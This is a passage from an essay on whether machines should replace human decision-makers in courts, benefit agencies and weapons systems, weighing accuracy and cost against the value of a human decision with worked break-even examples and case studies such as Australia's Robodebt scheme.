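The reviewer greatly improves the worst machine, makes no difference to the middle one and triples the errors of the best. When a machine is as good as the best one, a court can't use accuracy to justify reviewing every case unless its reviewers hardly ever overturn a correct decision. Otherwise, it would have to justify the practice by the value of human involvement, and there is little of that when a reviewer signs off in a hurry.

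The law could require a minimum of attention. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* contrasts two rulings about overworked officials. An American court accepted a board member's review of more than fifty immigration appeals in a day, at about ten minutes each. An Australian judge held that 43 minutes was too short for a minister to consider two cases with over 700 pages of material. A stricter rule would make the judge write down her own sentence before she sees the machine's. She would then have reasons of her own, and the court could count how often she abandoned them. But this would take her as long as judging without a machine, so the court might gain accuracy but would not save any of her time.

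If people review only the cases that someone appeals, they can spend more time on each. Crootof cites a 2019 press report of an Estonian plan in which an algorithm would decide contract claims of up to €7,000 and the losing party could appeal to a human judge. Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours. If a machine decided them all and 6% of the debtors appealed, staff could spend more than an hour on each appeal in those 2,000 hours.

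The 6% figure is the share of people in Los Angeles who respond when a creditor sues them over a debt. The other 94% would probably not appeal against the machine's decision either, so no human would consider their cases. A court could review a random sample of these cases to help find faults in the program, but most of the defendants still wouldn't get a hearing. The burglar is in a better position, since he is already in court and probably has a lawyer. An appeal could give him most of what he would otherwise lose, if a human judge considers his sentence afresh instead of only checking whether the machine's was reasonable.

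If people control only the rules, nobody considers the burglar individually. They may also have less control over the rules than they think. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, and programs written to follow its intent issued 1.5. The legislators who set the limit hadn't chosen between these results, so the choice fell to the programmers. To control the rules in practice, a legislature would have to approve and keep revising the program as well as the statute. Crootof fears that software would make law harder to change, because judges now adapt the law gradually as they meet new cases.

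### Choosing a machine

A litigant with a claim to a human judge may prefer to give it up for a faster or cheaper decision. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, has developed an AI Arbitrator for disputes that depend only on documents. According to TechYes' *Ai judges arbitration*, the system uses OpenAI's models and is meant to keep costs low. It can confirm with each side that it has understood the facts, and make sure that it rules on every issue. The association's head, Bridget McCormack, dealt with complaints that lower judges had overlooked evidence when she was chief justice of Michigan. Whether the system counts as a robot judge depends on whether a person has to approve its awards.

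A system can ask the parties whether it has understood them, which a rushed judge may not do. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people thought AI judges were fairer if the litigants got a hearing and the decision was easier to interpret. Two companies that disagree about an invoice might reasonably choose such a system over waiting a year for a human judge, and neither could then complain that it had been denied one.

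Both companies have to agree, though, because one can't give up the other's claim, and both need to know what they are giving up. Someone who accepted arbitration in the small print of an employment contract, years before any dispute, has made a much less meaningful choice. Consent also doesn't address the effects on other people. The harm Susienka fears, to judges' skills and citizens' sense of responsibility, grows with every litigant who chooses a machine.

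### Pasquale's case against bargaining

In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, Frank Pasquale imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts and let a program end their benefits with no appeal. He argues that the state should not offer this kind of choice to people who depend on the state. He thinks that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process includes a chance to explain one's case, a human judgment, an explanation and an appeal.

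Pasquale objects that people in desperate need can't weigh such an offer properly, especially if they aren't allowed to see how the program works. He also argues that each person who accepts puts pressure on the rest. He compares this to job applicants who put their grades on their CVs. Once many do, employers suspect that the others have something to hide, so almost everyone has to follow. Similarly, officials might come to suspect anyone who insists on a human hearing, and a program might learn to treat that insistence as a sign of fraud. Pasquale also thinks that selling due process degrades its meaning, because people should be able to find a human being behind the state's power.

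An automated system in Michigan accused more than 40,000 people of wrongly claiming benefits, and 93% of the accusations were false. If those people had signed away their right to appeal for $20 a month, they might have had no way to clear their names.

But forbidding the bargain could leave poor claimants with no decision at all. Worledge and colleagues note that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve someone who can't afford a lawyer. A claimant who needs her benefits to pay the rent gains little from a right to a human decision if the decision comes after her eviction. Pasquale could answer that the state should hire more judges instead of profiting from its own delays. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the claimant while she waits.

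Pasquale compares such deals to plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor might threaten a defendant with a hundred years in prison unless he accepts five to eight. The comparison fits a government that deliberately lets its queues grow so that people will give up their rights. It fits less well where the delay comes from a real shortage of money and the machine offers a way to avoid it.

Much of what is wrong with Pasquale's $20 deal is the surveillance, the secrecy and the ban on appeals, and a state could offer a machine's decision without any of them. It could let the program grant claims but not refuse them, and send every doubtful claim to a person. Nobody would then lose benefits by a machine's decision alone, and the queue for a human hearing would be shorter. The state would pay some claims by mistake, which may be acceptable for benefits but not for disputes between two private parties,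 where a wrongful win harms the other party. The pressure that worries Pasquale would also be weaker, because asking for a person would no longer make a claimant look suspicious.

### What people prefer

In June 2025 Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans selected to match the population by age, gender and education. Their study, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, described a landlord and a tenant who fail to settle a dispute and go to court, where an AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the benefits of such mediation outweigh the risks, from 1 ("do not agree") to 5 ("fully agree"). The average was 3.28, which is slightly favourable, but opinions varied widely.

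Respondents most often mentioned the risk that the AI would make errors, followed by the lack of a human element. The main benefits they expected were saving time and money. One respondent hoped that AI would help people who can't afford a lawyer, while another thought it "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict". People who considered AI fair were more favourable, but respondents' opinions of the German legal system made no clear difference. So the support doesn't seem to come mainly from people who have lost faith in judges.

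These answers concern a rental dispute, and people might feel differently about prison. Kieslich and colleagues cite another German survey, whose respondents saw high risks and limited benefits in having AI decide legal cases. A rating out of five doesn't measure how many extra errors, or how many months of delay, someone would accept to have a human judge. Researchers could ask about that directly, which would be more useful to a court deciding whether to automate.

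The public's preference for human judges matters partly because courts depend on people accepting their decisions. It is also some evidence of what is valuable, since people who have been through a court case may notice things that philosophers miss. But it can't settle how much a human decision is worth, because some of it rests on beliefs about AI's errors that may be mistaken or out of date.

The participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments were also content with minimal review. If they wanted someone to think about the case, we would expect them to object to a reviewer who barely looked at it. They may have cared only that a human had the final say, or assumed that the reviewer did more than the description suggested. Either way, their approval doesn't show that anyone really judged the defendant. A majority's approval also can't waive an individual's claim. A Black defendant who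 isn't reassured by a brief human review has just as strong a complaint even though most white participants were reassured.

### Soldiers and bystanders

In war, the people with the most at stake can't choose whether autonomous weapons are used against them. An enemy soldier who enlisted may have accepted the risk of death, but not necessarily every way of being killed. A conscript may not have accepted even the risk of death, and a civilian near a target has not. Governments could sign a treaty permitting autonomous weapons, but they would be consenting on behalf of people who might object.

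An army might argue that civilians *would* choose the machine if it were less likely to kill them. Many probably would, but then the lower risk, rather than anyone's consent, justifies the weapon, as in Simpson and Müller's test. A civilian killed by a weapon's mistake never agreed to that risk, unlike a company that accepted AI arbitration knowing it might lose.

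## How to weigh the gain against the loss

Neither the burglar nor a civilian near a target gets to choose between a human and a machine, so somebody else has to decide whether the machine's advantages make up for the loss of a human decision. People who think the two can be weighed need to know how large the advantages are, which depends first on which humans they compare the machine with.

### Which humans to compare the machine with

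The standard for judging a machine can be an ideal human service or the service people would actually get. Millions of people have no access to a school or a doctor, and Tasioulas thinks it would be "perverse" to deny them a mediocre robot tutor or physician for the sake of a human service they will never receive. Similarly, a machine doesn't take a human decision away from a claimant who would have given up in a long court queue before a judge reached her case.

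Both the gain and the loss depend on which human the machine replaces. A defendant loses less when the machine replaces a hurried judge than when it replaces an attentive one, and he probably gains more, because the hurried judge is likely to make more mistakes. It would therefore be wrong to calculate the gain from the hurried judge's error rate and the loss from the value of the attentive judge's decision.

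The realistic alternatives to a robot judge also include arrangements the court hasn't tried yet, such as hiring more judges or giving its present judges the machine's advice. If the court can afford either, the machine has to do better than that arrangement as well as the existing one.

### The break-even value

The judge and economist Richard Posner held that a legal procedure should minimise the sum of two costs, the cost of wrong decisions and the cost of running the system. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, uses the trade-off between these costs to frame the debate about robot judges. For human judges, the total cost per case is their error rate times the cost of an error, plus what it costs to run the court. For a machine it is the same sum with the machine's figures, plus any side effects, such as the decline of judges' skills or the risk of sabotage. Subtracting the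 machine's total from the humans' total gives:

Break-even value per case = (human error rate − machine error rate) × cost of an error + savings − side effects

A human decision would need to be worth this much per case to offset the machine's advantage. The court should keep its judges if a human decision is worth more than that, and use the machine if it is worth less.

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends break-even analysis to government agencies that must weigh something they can't price, such as dignity. One of its examples is an American rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the cameras would cost at least $200 million more than the benefits that the Department of Transportation could express in money. The department went ahead anyway, partly because some of the drivers who reverse over small children are the children's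 parents, and the standard figure for the value of a life leaves out a parent's lifelong anguish. Break-even analysis narrows the decision to roughly whether preventing that anguish is worth $200 million, but the department still has to judge whether it is.

### A small claim

The numbers in this example are invented. Human judges decide 12% of small claims wrongly and a machine decides 9% wrongly. Each error costs €1,500, the machine's faster decision is worth €40 a case, and there are no side effects. In 100 cases the machine avoids three errors, which saves €4,500, or €45 a case. With the €40 for speed, the total gain is €85 a case. Both parties lose the human decision, so the loss would equal the gain if a human decision were worth €42.50 to each of them.

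If giving the judges the machine's advice cut their error rate to 10% at no extra cost, the break-even value of replacing them would fall to €55.

Setting the cost of an error requires a moral judgment, just as setting the value of the human decision does. If a court wrongly orders a tenant to pay her landlord €1,500, the landlord gains what the tenant loses. The €1,500 in the formula therefore has to represent how bad it is for a court to take from someone what is rightfully hers. Someone who thinks this is twice as bad should use €3,000, which raises the break-even value to €130.

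To judge whether €85 is a lot, Sunstein would look for upper or lower bounds on the value of a human decision, and for comparable cases that already have a price. An arbitration service that offered both human and AI arbitrators could provide such a price. If well-informed companies regularly paid €100 extra for a human to decide disputes of this size, a human decision would seem to be worth more than €85 to them. Without such evidence, a court could at least conclude that automation is justified if a human decision is worth less than €85.

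Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure, though. Sunstein imagines that people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. He says it would make little sense to charge them for access, and doubts that $200 captures how much access would improve their lives. A poor tenant might likewise offer only €10 for a human judge because she needs the rest of her money for food. Posner and Sunstein (2020) still think willingness to pay is the best way to measure the welfare people lose when something they value morally is compromised. But they accept that preventing this loss isn't the main reason to protect moral values. If the tenant has a claim to a human judge, that claim doesn't depend on how upset she would be to lose one.

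Others object to putting any price on dignity. Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, sees the appeal of pricing it, since officials would have to turn a "squishy" idea into concrete numbers and couldn't use it to justify whatever they liked. But a human decision may be valuable in a different way from money, so no sum would be equivalent to it. That seems plausible, yet a court with a limited budget still has to choose. If it keeps its judges in the small claims example, it gives up €85 a case, whether or not anyone calls that a price.

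### A prison sentence

For sentencing, the calculation can use time in prison instead of money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine would reduce the error rate by two percentage points, and that each error makes a sentence one year too long. Two per cent of a year is 7.3 days, so defendants would serve about a week longer on average under a human judge.

It is easier to think about whether someone would serve extra time to have a human judge than about how much dignity is worth. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami could have asked the offenders who said they preferred human judges whether they would serve an extra week to have one. Some might say yes, particularly if they expected a judge to listen. Others might decide that a few minutes of a judge's attention is not worth a week in a cell.

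The week is an average. If the court kept its judges, 20 of every 1,000 defendants would spend an extra year in prison, and the other 980 would serve no extra time. The calculation also counts only sentences that are too long. If half of the errors the machine avoided were sentences that were too short, the gain to defendants would be under four days, and the rest of the benefit would go to victims and the public. A court that quoted a single rate for both kinds of error could make the machine look twice as good for defendants as it was.

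### When the error rate is uncertain or unequal

Nobody would know the machine's error rate as exactly as these examples assume. In the small claims example, other rates would give these results:

| Machine's error rate | Break-even value per case |
|---|---|
| 6% | €130 |
| 9% | €85 |
| 12% | €40 |
| 15% | −€5 |

The machine is the better choice even when it makes as many errors as the judges, because it is faster. If a human decision had no value in itself, the machine could get up to 14.7% of cases wrong before the court should reject it. If a human decision were worth €50 in itself, the limit would be about 11.3%.

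Many lawyers would refuse to trade accuracy for speed this freely. According to Hasday, accuracy almost always comes first under American civil procedure, and courts give some up only when a slight gain in accuracy would cost a disproportionate amount. He observes that with robot judges, people instead ask whether the machines are "accurate enough" that human judges aren't worth the money. A court that followed the traditional approach would reject a machine with a 14% error rate, even though its break-even value is positive.

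Uncertainty alone doesn't lower the break-even value. Suppose the sentencing program is equally likely to reduce errors by five percentage points or to increase them by one. It would then save each defendant 18 days or take nearly four from him, so the average gain is still about a week. But uncertainty does make the program worth testing before it is adopted. If the court could find out which was true, and kept its judges when the program was worse, the expected gain would rise from 7.3 days to 9.1. Testing is especially valuable because one program may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

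An average can also hide a large loss to a minority. Suppose human judges give an excessive sentence to 10% of defendants in each of two groups, while the program does so to 8% of defendants overall. The program again reduces the error rate by two percentage points.

| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by human judges | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Errors by the program | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
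| Change in expected prison time per person | 18 days less | 37 days more |

The average defendant still gains about a week. But people in group B would lose the human decision and also expect to spend five more weeks in prison, so the court can't tell them that a shorter sentence makes up for losing the human decision. If group B is people charged with an unusual offence, the court can send those cases to human judges and use the program for the rest. If the groups are races, giving people different kinds of judge because of their race would itself be wrong, and the court should probably keep human judges for everyone until someone fixes the program.

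### Who gains and who loses

The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. Some philosophers reject this because they think small benefits to different people can't justify a serious loss to one person, no matter how many people benefit. On their view, a policy has to be acceptable to each individual, so it matters who gains and who loses.

Each defendant receives both the gain and the loss from an accurate sentencing program, so the program is fairly easy to defend on these terms, as long as its errors don't fall mainly on one group.

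Savings are different because each person's share can be tiny. Suppose the program also saves €200 a case in a country that sentences 50,000 people a year. The total is €10 million, but shared among ten million taxpayers it comes to €1 each. Someone who rejects adding up gains across people would say that no taxpayer's €1 is important enough to justify depriving a burglar of a human judge. They would leave the savings out of the formula unless the state spends them on something that matters as much to particular people as a human judge does to the burglar, such as a kidney transplant.

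In war, the gain and the loss fall on different people. Suppose that using an autonomous weapon instead of human soldiers over a campaign would kill ten fewer civilians, and that 100 enemy soldiers would die either way. Each of those 100 would lose having a human decide whether to kill them. If we add gains and losses across people, this loss cancels the gain only if the human decision is worth a tenth of a life to each enemy soldier. That seems like a lot, given that they would be killed anyway.

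Comparing individuals one at a time, rather than adding up their gains and losses, still favours the autonomous weapon, even though the army can't use the civilians' gain to compensate the enemy soldier. A civilian who would otherwise be killed has much more at stake than a soldier who would die by one means or another, so the comparison would favour the weapon even if it spared only one civilian.

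The result is less clear if we compare people's prospects before the campaign begins. If 100,000 civilians live in the area, the weapon reduces each one's risk of death by only one in 10,000. An enemy soldier could say that this is a small benefit to weigh against his chance of being killed by a machine. So people who refuse to add up gains and losses across individuals still have to decide whether to compare each person's risk or what eventually happens to each person. Comparing what happens seems more convincing here, because the army knows that some civilians will die if it rejects the weapon, though not which ones.

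### What a constraint or a threshold changes

Someone who thinks there is an absolute constraint against robot judges won't use the formula to decide whether to allow them. They can still use it to estimate how much wrongful imprisonment results from the constraint. In the sentencing example, this is a week per defendant, or about 1,000 years for every 50,000 people sentenced.

A threshold view needs an additional number. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose using mathematical threshold functions to determine when an act may breach a constraint. Suppose someone sets the threshold for automating prison sentences at 30 days per defendant. A gain of 7.3 days isn't enough, and the program would have to reduce errors by more than eight percentage points instead of two. She might value a human decision at only five days in prison, and would then choose the program if she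 were simply weighing the gain against the loss. Her threshold is higher because she thinks a court needs more than a slight net benefit before it may breach the constraint.

She also has to decide which benefits count towards the threshold, which is €60 in the small claims example. The machine passes if speed counts, because the total is then €85, but fails if only avoided errors count, because they are worth €45. Excluding speed and money makes sense if the constraint is meant to stop the state from trading people's claims for convenience, but a long delay can itself be unjust.

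Any precise threshold leads to odd results near the line. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the view that an act forbidden below the threshold becomes permissible or even mandatory above it. With a 30-day threshold, a program that saved 29 days would be forbidden, while one that saved 31 might be compulsory. It is hard to believe that two days could matter so much. A supporter could reasonably reply that the threshold is vague and that 30 days is a convenient approximation, but then the mathematics gives no clear answer in close cases.

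### When nobody is sure what counts as better

All of these calculations assume that someone knows which decisions are errors, and that can be unclear even in baseball. Hasday discusses "robot umpires", which use radar to judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, a space above home plate. They are more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. But under the written rules, a pitch that only clips the bottom of the zone's front edge is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. Somebody had to choose between the rulebook and the custom before engineers could count the machine's errors on such pitches.

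Judges face harder choices of this kind. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that these choices create a problem for the better-decision argument because they involve normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if all the facts were known. A judge may know everything about a burglary and still be unsure whether to follow the letter of the law, its purpose, or her sense of justice. Cox calls a complete theory of what a judge should do a "jurisprudence". She thinks supporters of the better-decision argument either assume we know which jurisprudence is right or suppose we should just pick the most plausible one and build it into the machine.

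She uses two cases to show why it is a mistake to follow only the favoured theory. In one, a court is 51% confident in a legal theory that allows it to rule for either side, and 49% confident in another under which only the plaintiff should win. Ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories. But a machine that follows only the favoured theory might rule for the defendant, taking a 49% risk of being wrong for no benefit.

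In her other case, the court is 90% confident in a theory of law that favours the defendant, but under that theory a ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, which has the remaining 10%, a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If we rate the severity of the minor mistake at 1 and the huge one at 100, ruling for the plaintiff has an expected severity of 0.9 and ruling for the defendant has an expected severity of 10. The plaintiff should win, although the court is fairly sure that the defendant has the better case. A machine programmed with only the more probable theory would rule for the defendant, because it does not factor in how bad the mistake would be if that theory were false.

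Suppose the program in the burglar's case bases sentences only on the harm done and the offender's criminal record, because its designers were 90% sure that nothing else should matter. The burglar has repaid his victim, who has asked the court not to imprison him. Letting him off would be slightly too lenient if the designers are right, but imprisoning him would be a serious injustice if his amends should count. A judge who shared the designers' doubts could reasonably spare him, whereas the program would send him to prison.

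The better-decision argument looks weaker as a result. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, and Cox replies that this is "cold comfort" when nobody is sure what to calibrate the machine to. Volokh's panel of retired judges does not avoid the problem, even though its members can hold different theories. They would grade opinions by how persuasive they are, and an opinion can persuade nine judges out of ten while the tenth thinks the result is a disaster.

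However, her argument is mainly about machines that apply one fixed theory, and not every machine has to. She discusses a newer approach from computer science in which a machine is uncertain about its objective, acts cautiously and asks people questions. Language models can also describe how several theories would treat a case. Her argument counts against human judges as well if they commit to one legal philosophy and never reconsider it.

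A machine that allowed for several theories would still need someone to decide how much weight each should get. If the designers set the weights once for all cases, they would again settle in advance what a judge could reconsider when she met the burglar. Cox calls this the problem of the "scope of choice", and compares it to following a set diet or ordering each meal separately. Drivers need general rules, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think. Cox suspects that courts are different, because part of their job is to confront hard cases one at a time. This seems right for unusual criminal sentences, but it is less persuasive for routine debt cases, where people benefit from knowing the rule beforehand and the stakes rarely differ much between theories.

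Normative uncertainty also weakens one of the arguments for human judges. Cox imagines a bystander who hacks a runaway driverless car and steers it into a cyclist to save a group of students. The cyclist sues her, and the judge is evenly divided between a theory on which the cyclist clearly wins and one on which the bystander clearly wins. Since he can't do better, it is rational for him to toss a coin. But the case isn't a toss-up under either theory, so an opinion that mentioned the coin would be wrong under both. He therefore gives legal reasons for the side that won the toss, even though those reasons didn't decide the case.

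If judges often did something like this, they would give litigants fewer honest explanations than the defenders of answerability suppose, and the human decision would be worth less. Cox thinks the problem extends to judges who weigh their theories in more sophisticated ways. But a judge could admit that she found a case close and explain what decided it. The losing party might well respect her more for it, even if her opinion gave less guidance to other courts.

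### Dividing confidence between two moral views

The same reasoning applies to whether to use the machine at all. Suppose an official is 70% confident in the better-decision argument, under which a human decision has no value of its own. She is 30% confident that it does, and that for a prison sentence this value equals 30 days in prison. The program would save each defendant 7.3 days.

| View | Her confidence | Net effect of using the program, per defendant |
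|---|---|---|
| Only the quality of the decision matters | 70% | Gain of 7.3 days |
| A human decision is worth 30 days | 30% | Loss of 22.7 days |
| Average, weighted by confidence | | Loss of 1.7 days |

If she followed only the view she finds more plausible, she would use the program. But if she also considers the stakes, she should keep the judge, as she should whenever her confidence in the second view is above about 24%.

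This method can also support using the program. Another official might be 70% confident that a human decision is worth eight days and 30% confident that it is worth nothing. The view he thinks more likely supports keeping the judge, because eight days is more than 7.3. But when both views are weighted by his confidence, a human decision is worth an average of only 5.6 days, so he should use the program.

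The two views may not share a scale. The example measures both in days of wrongful imprisonment, which is reasonable if they agree about how bad that is. But someone could object that disrespect and imprisonment are different kinds of wrong, and that the second view gives no reason to equate losing a human decision with 30 days of imprisonment rather than three or 300. If we instead treat the stakes as equally important on each view, so that neither counts for more just because its numbers are larger, we should follow the more plausible view, and the first official should use the program after all.

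Absolute constraints are even harder to weigh. If breaching one is infinitely bad, even a 1% chance that the constraint exists outweighs any number of years in prison, and the official could never use the program. That gives far too much influence to a view she thinks is almost certainly false. She could give the breach a large finite value instead, but at 1% confidence, a value of 1,000 days would rule the program out and 500 days would not. Someone who believes in the constraint would reject both values because he doesn't think of a breach as a quantity.

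Cox says nobody has solved this problem, and notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson recently undermined a leading solution that Gustafsson himself had once defended. Cox (2023), an earlier article on human judges, likewise only sketches an answer modelled on expected utility. So the method can't produce a verdict that everyone should accept, but an official can try several scales and see whether her answer changes. In the small claims example, if she is 30% confident that a human decision has value of its own, that value would have to exceed €283 per case to justify keeping the judge. This is nearly a fifth of the cost of an error, and she may think it too high on any scale she finds plausible.

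## Where the balance favours automation and where it does not

An official who can't decide which moral view is right can still act confidently when all of them lead to the same choice, as they do for some decisions. They conflict more sharply over decisions such as sentencing, where a machine might reduce injustice but the person affected has a strong claim to a human judge.

Besides the size of the gain, two features of a decision matter a great deal. One is whether it evaluates a person, since Tasioulas locates most of the loss in decisions about what somebody merits, deserves or has a right to. The other is whether anyone can undo a mistake. If a human can reverse the decision later, errors cost less, and the appeal restores some of what the machine took away. On the evidence available at the end of 2026, the three views seem to give these verdicts:

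| Decision | Evaluates a person? | Reversible? | Better-decision argument | Human decision as a constraint | Human decision as a value that can be outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit calculation | No | Mostly | Automate | Allow | Automate |
| Intercepting missiles | No | No | Automate | Allow | Automate |
| Small claims | Slightly | Mostly | Automate once accurate enough | Keep the judge, or at least a full human appeal | Automate, with a human appeal |
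| Bail | Predicts behaviour | Partly | Automate if trials show a gain | A human must order detention | Automate release only |
| Asylum | Often judges honesty | Not after deportation | Not while nobody can check accuracy | A human must refuse | Automate some grants only |
| Prison sentences | Yes | Partly | Possibly, later | Keep the judge | Keep the judge in most cases |
| Attacks on people | Judges status, not desert | No | Not without better evidence | Forbid | Not without a large, proven gain |

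The constraint column describes someone about as strict as Asaro. Susienka, who allows exceptions, would often side with the last column.

### Benefit calculations

Norway began calculating housing benefit by computer in the early 1970s. The amount depends on facts such as a household's income, size and housing costs, so once the agency has them there is almost nothing left to decide. The program now takes much of this information from public registers, and applicants who think the result is wrong can appeal.

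Automating payments set by a legislated formula makes them faster and more uniform, and frees officials for harder cases. Very little is lost, because a clerk who worked out the same sum by hand would have no reasons of her own for the result and no power to be merciful. Legislators chose the formula and can defend it in public, as they can with a fixed fine. Supporters of all three views can therefore accept the program. A constraint that forbade it would also seem to forbid a clerk from using a calculator. Even Pasquale, who rejects most bargains over due process, makes an exception for the most trivial or routine cases.

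Deciding a benefit claim can also require judgment about the claimant's life, though, such as whether two people live together as a couple or whether an illness prevents someone from working. An agency can send those questions to an official and still let the program calculate the payment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also looked like simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly income benefit claimants had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If the two seemed to conflict and the claimant didn't supply proof such as old payslips, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the claimant's income for each fortnight.

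Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system records A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It then bills her for benefits to which she was fully entitled.

When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. It had to drop the debts, refund the money and pay another A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Refunds could not undo all the harm. A royal commission, which called the scheme "neither fair nor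 legal" in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but the rule people had given it was wrong, because the law required the government to use claimants' actual earnings in each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. An official applying the same rule by hand would have made the same mistakes, so Robodebt is not a simple case of a machine deciding worse than a human.

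Robodebt's removal of officials still made the damage much greater. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, and could ask an employer when somebody had worked. The automated system was soon sending about 20,000 notices a week, and left claimants to disprove debts that were sometimes years old. Robodebt fails by the better-decision argument as clearly as it does by the other views, because its decisions were worse than those they replaced.

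The two schemes differ partly because Norway's program applies the legal rule itself, while Australia's applied a simpler substitute. An agency can check for such a substitute by having officials work through a sample of cases from the original records. Another difference is that Robodebt accused people of owing money. The state can usually bear the loss if a program wrongly grants someone A$50, but a person living on benefits may not be able to bear a false debt of A$2,000. An agency could reasonably let a program pay claims on its own but require an official to establish each debt.

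### Incoming missiles

A missile that flies just above the sea can stay below a warship's horizon until it is about 27 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, it arrives 30 seconds later. A short-range gun such as the Phalanx can hit it only over the last two kilometres or so, which the missile covers in little more than two seconds. An operator can't make a considered decision in that time, let alone several if several missiles arrive together.

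Automating missile defence can save the lives of the crew, and little of value is lost because a missile is owed no consideration and can't surrender. Tasioulas observes that comprehensive human supervision on the battlefield may be incompatible with the promised benefits of autonomous weapons. This is truer of missile defence than of most attacks, since a human who insisted on approving every shot would often approve it too late.

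Although the shot cannot be undone, all three views agree here, because even a strict constraint against letting machines decide to kill people can allow this.

The agreement covers missiles, however, and a defensive system can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriots did in 2003. The airmen who died were not the intended targets, so the main objection to their deaths is that the system and its operators made a mistake. An army can reduce this danger without giving up speed. It could let the system fire by itself at objects whose flight no crewed aircraft could match, and require a person to decide about anything else when there is time. It could also keep the automatic mode off when few missiles are likely and many friendly aircraft are flying, because a larger share of alarms will then be false.

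### Small claims and the Estonian robot judge

Many people believe that Estonia has a robot judge or is building one. The story comes from a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the Ministry of Justice wanted software to decide contract disputes worth up to €7,000. Crootof and many other writers on AI and law have cited press coverage of this plan.

In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a statement headed "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", in which it called the article misleading and said that there had been no such project, nor even an ambition to start one. The ministry did want to automate more of the order for payment procedure, a simplified way to collect debts that the debtor doesn't dispute, but it said that this would not involve AI. A procedure for undisputed debts is closer to Norway's housing benefit than to a trial. Estonia therefore provides no evidence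 about how well a robot judge would work or whether the public would accept one. Private AI arbitration is a better place to look for that evidence.

Where small-claims courts have long queues, automation would give claimants a decision within weeks instead of years, and many of them would otherwise get no decision at all. The loss from removing the judge is modest. A court deciding whether a customer must pay for a badly fitted kitchen may have to decide who is telling the truth, but it rarely has to decide what anyone deserves, and it can correct a mistake by ordering the winner to return the money.

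On the better-decision argument, a court should switch to a machine once the machine is about as accurate as the judges, and perhaps slightly earlier because it is faster. Someone who thinks the value of a human decision can be outweighed will probably agree, provided the losing party can have a human judge consider the case afresh. In the invented example, keeping the human judge is justified only if a human decision is worth more than €85 a case, and it is hard to believe that a hurried hearing about an invoice is worth that much to the two parties. Asaro would probably still object, since he denies that any level of performance justifies replacing the human. But his idea of due process includes being able to appeal to another person's understanding, which a full review by a human judge would provide.

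Debt cases need more protection, because most people sued by creditors never respond and so wouldn't appeal either. A court could let the program *reject* requests for judgment when the creditor's documents don't support them, since the creditor can correct the documents and file again. Staff could spend the time saved on cases where the debtor is about to lose wages.

### Why bail differs from sentencing

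A court decided whether to jail the burglar before his trial and later sentenced him. Tasioulas suggests that a court may rely more heavily on predictions in the bail decision, because he thinks the acceptability of an algorithm depends on what a court uses it for. He argues that accurate prediction matters most in some contexts, and that a bail decision does not carry "anything like the same level of moral opprobrium" as a sentence.

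A judge deciding whether to grant bail to a man charged with burglary considers whether he is likely to return to court or, in many places, whether he is dangerous. If she refuses, she isn't blaming him for the burglary, because the law presumes he is innocent until trial. When a judge sentences a burglar, she tells him how serious his wrong was and what he deserves for it, and he might want a person to be answerable for that judgment. A program that predicts well would therefore do most of what a bail hearing requires, but it would not serve the main purpose of a sentencing hearing.

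This is a good reason to treat the two decisions differently, but it doesn't show that bail needs no human judgment. Being jailed before trial is much like being jailed after it, even though nobody has condemned the person. Someone who spends two months in jail may lose his job and home, or plead guilty to get out. For Susienka, a person's claim to a human decision depends on what is at stake for them, and by that standard detention before trial seems to qualify.

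Tasioulas also doubts whether a court should use a risk score to judge a defendant by how other people who share his characteristics behaved. He asks whether respect for the defendant's autonomy requires the court to look at his own words and deeds instead. He thinks the problem is worse when the characteristics result from past injustice. The objection also applies to human judges, who generalise in the same way. But it suggests that a court should prefer a program that relies on the defendant's record of missed court dates to one that relies on his address, even if the second is slightly more accurate.

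The two outcomes of a bail hearing don't require the same safeguards. A court could let a program release defendants but not detain them. If a judge has ten hours for 100 defendants, she can give each one six minutes. If the program releases the 60 lowest-risk defendants, she has 15 minutes for each of the other 40, and nobody goes to jail without a human decision. The court can also check the program's work by counting how many of those 60 return for their court dates.

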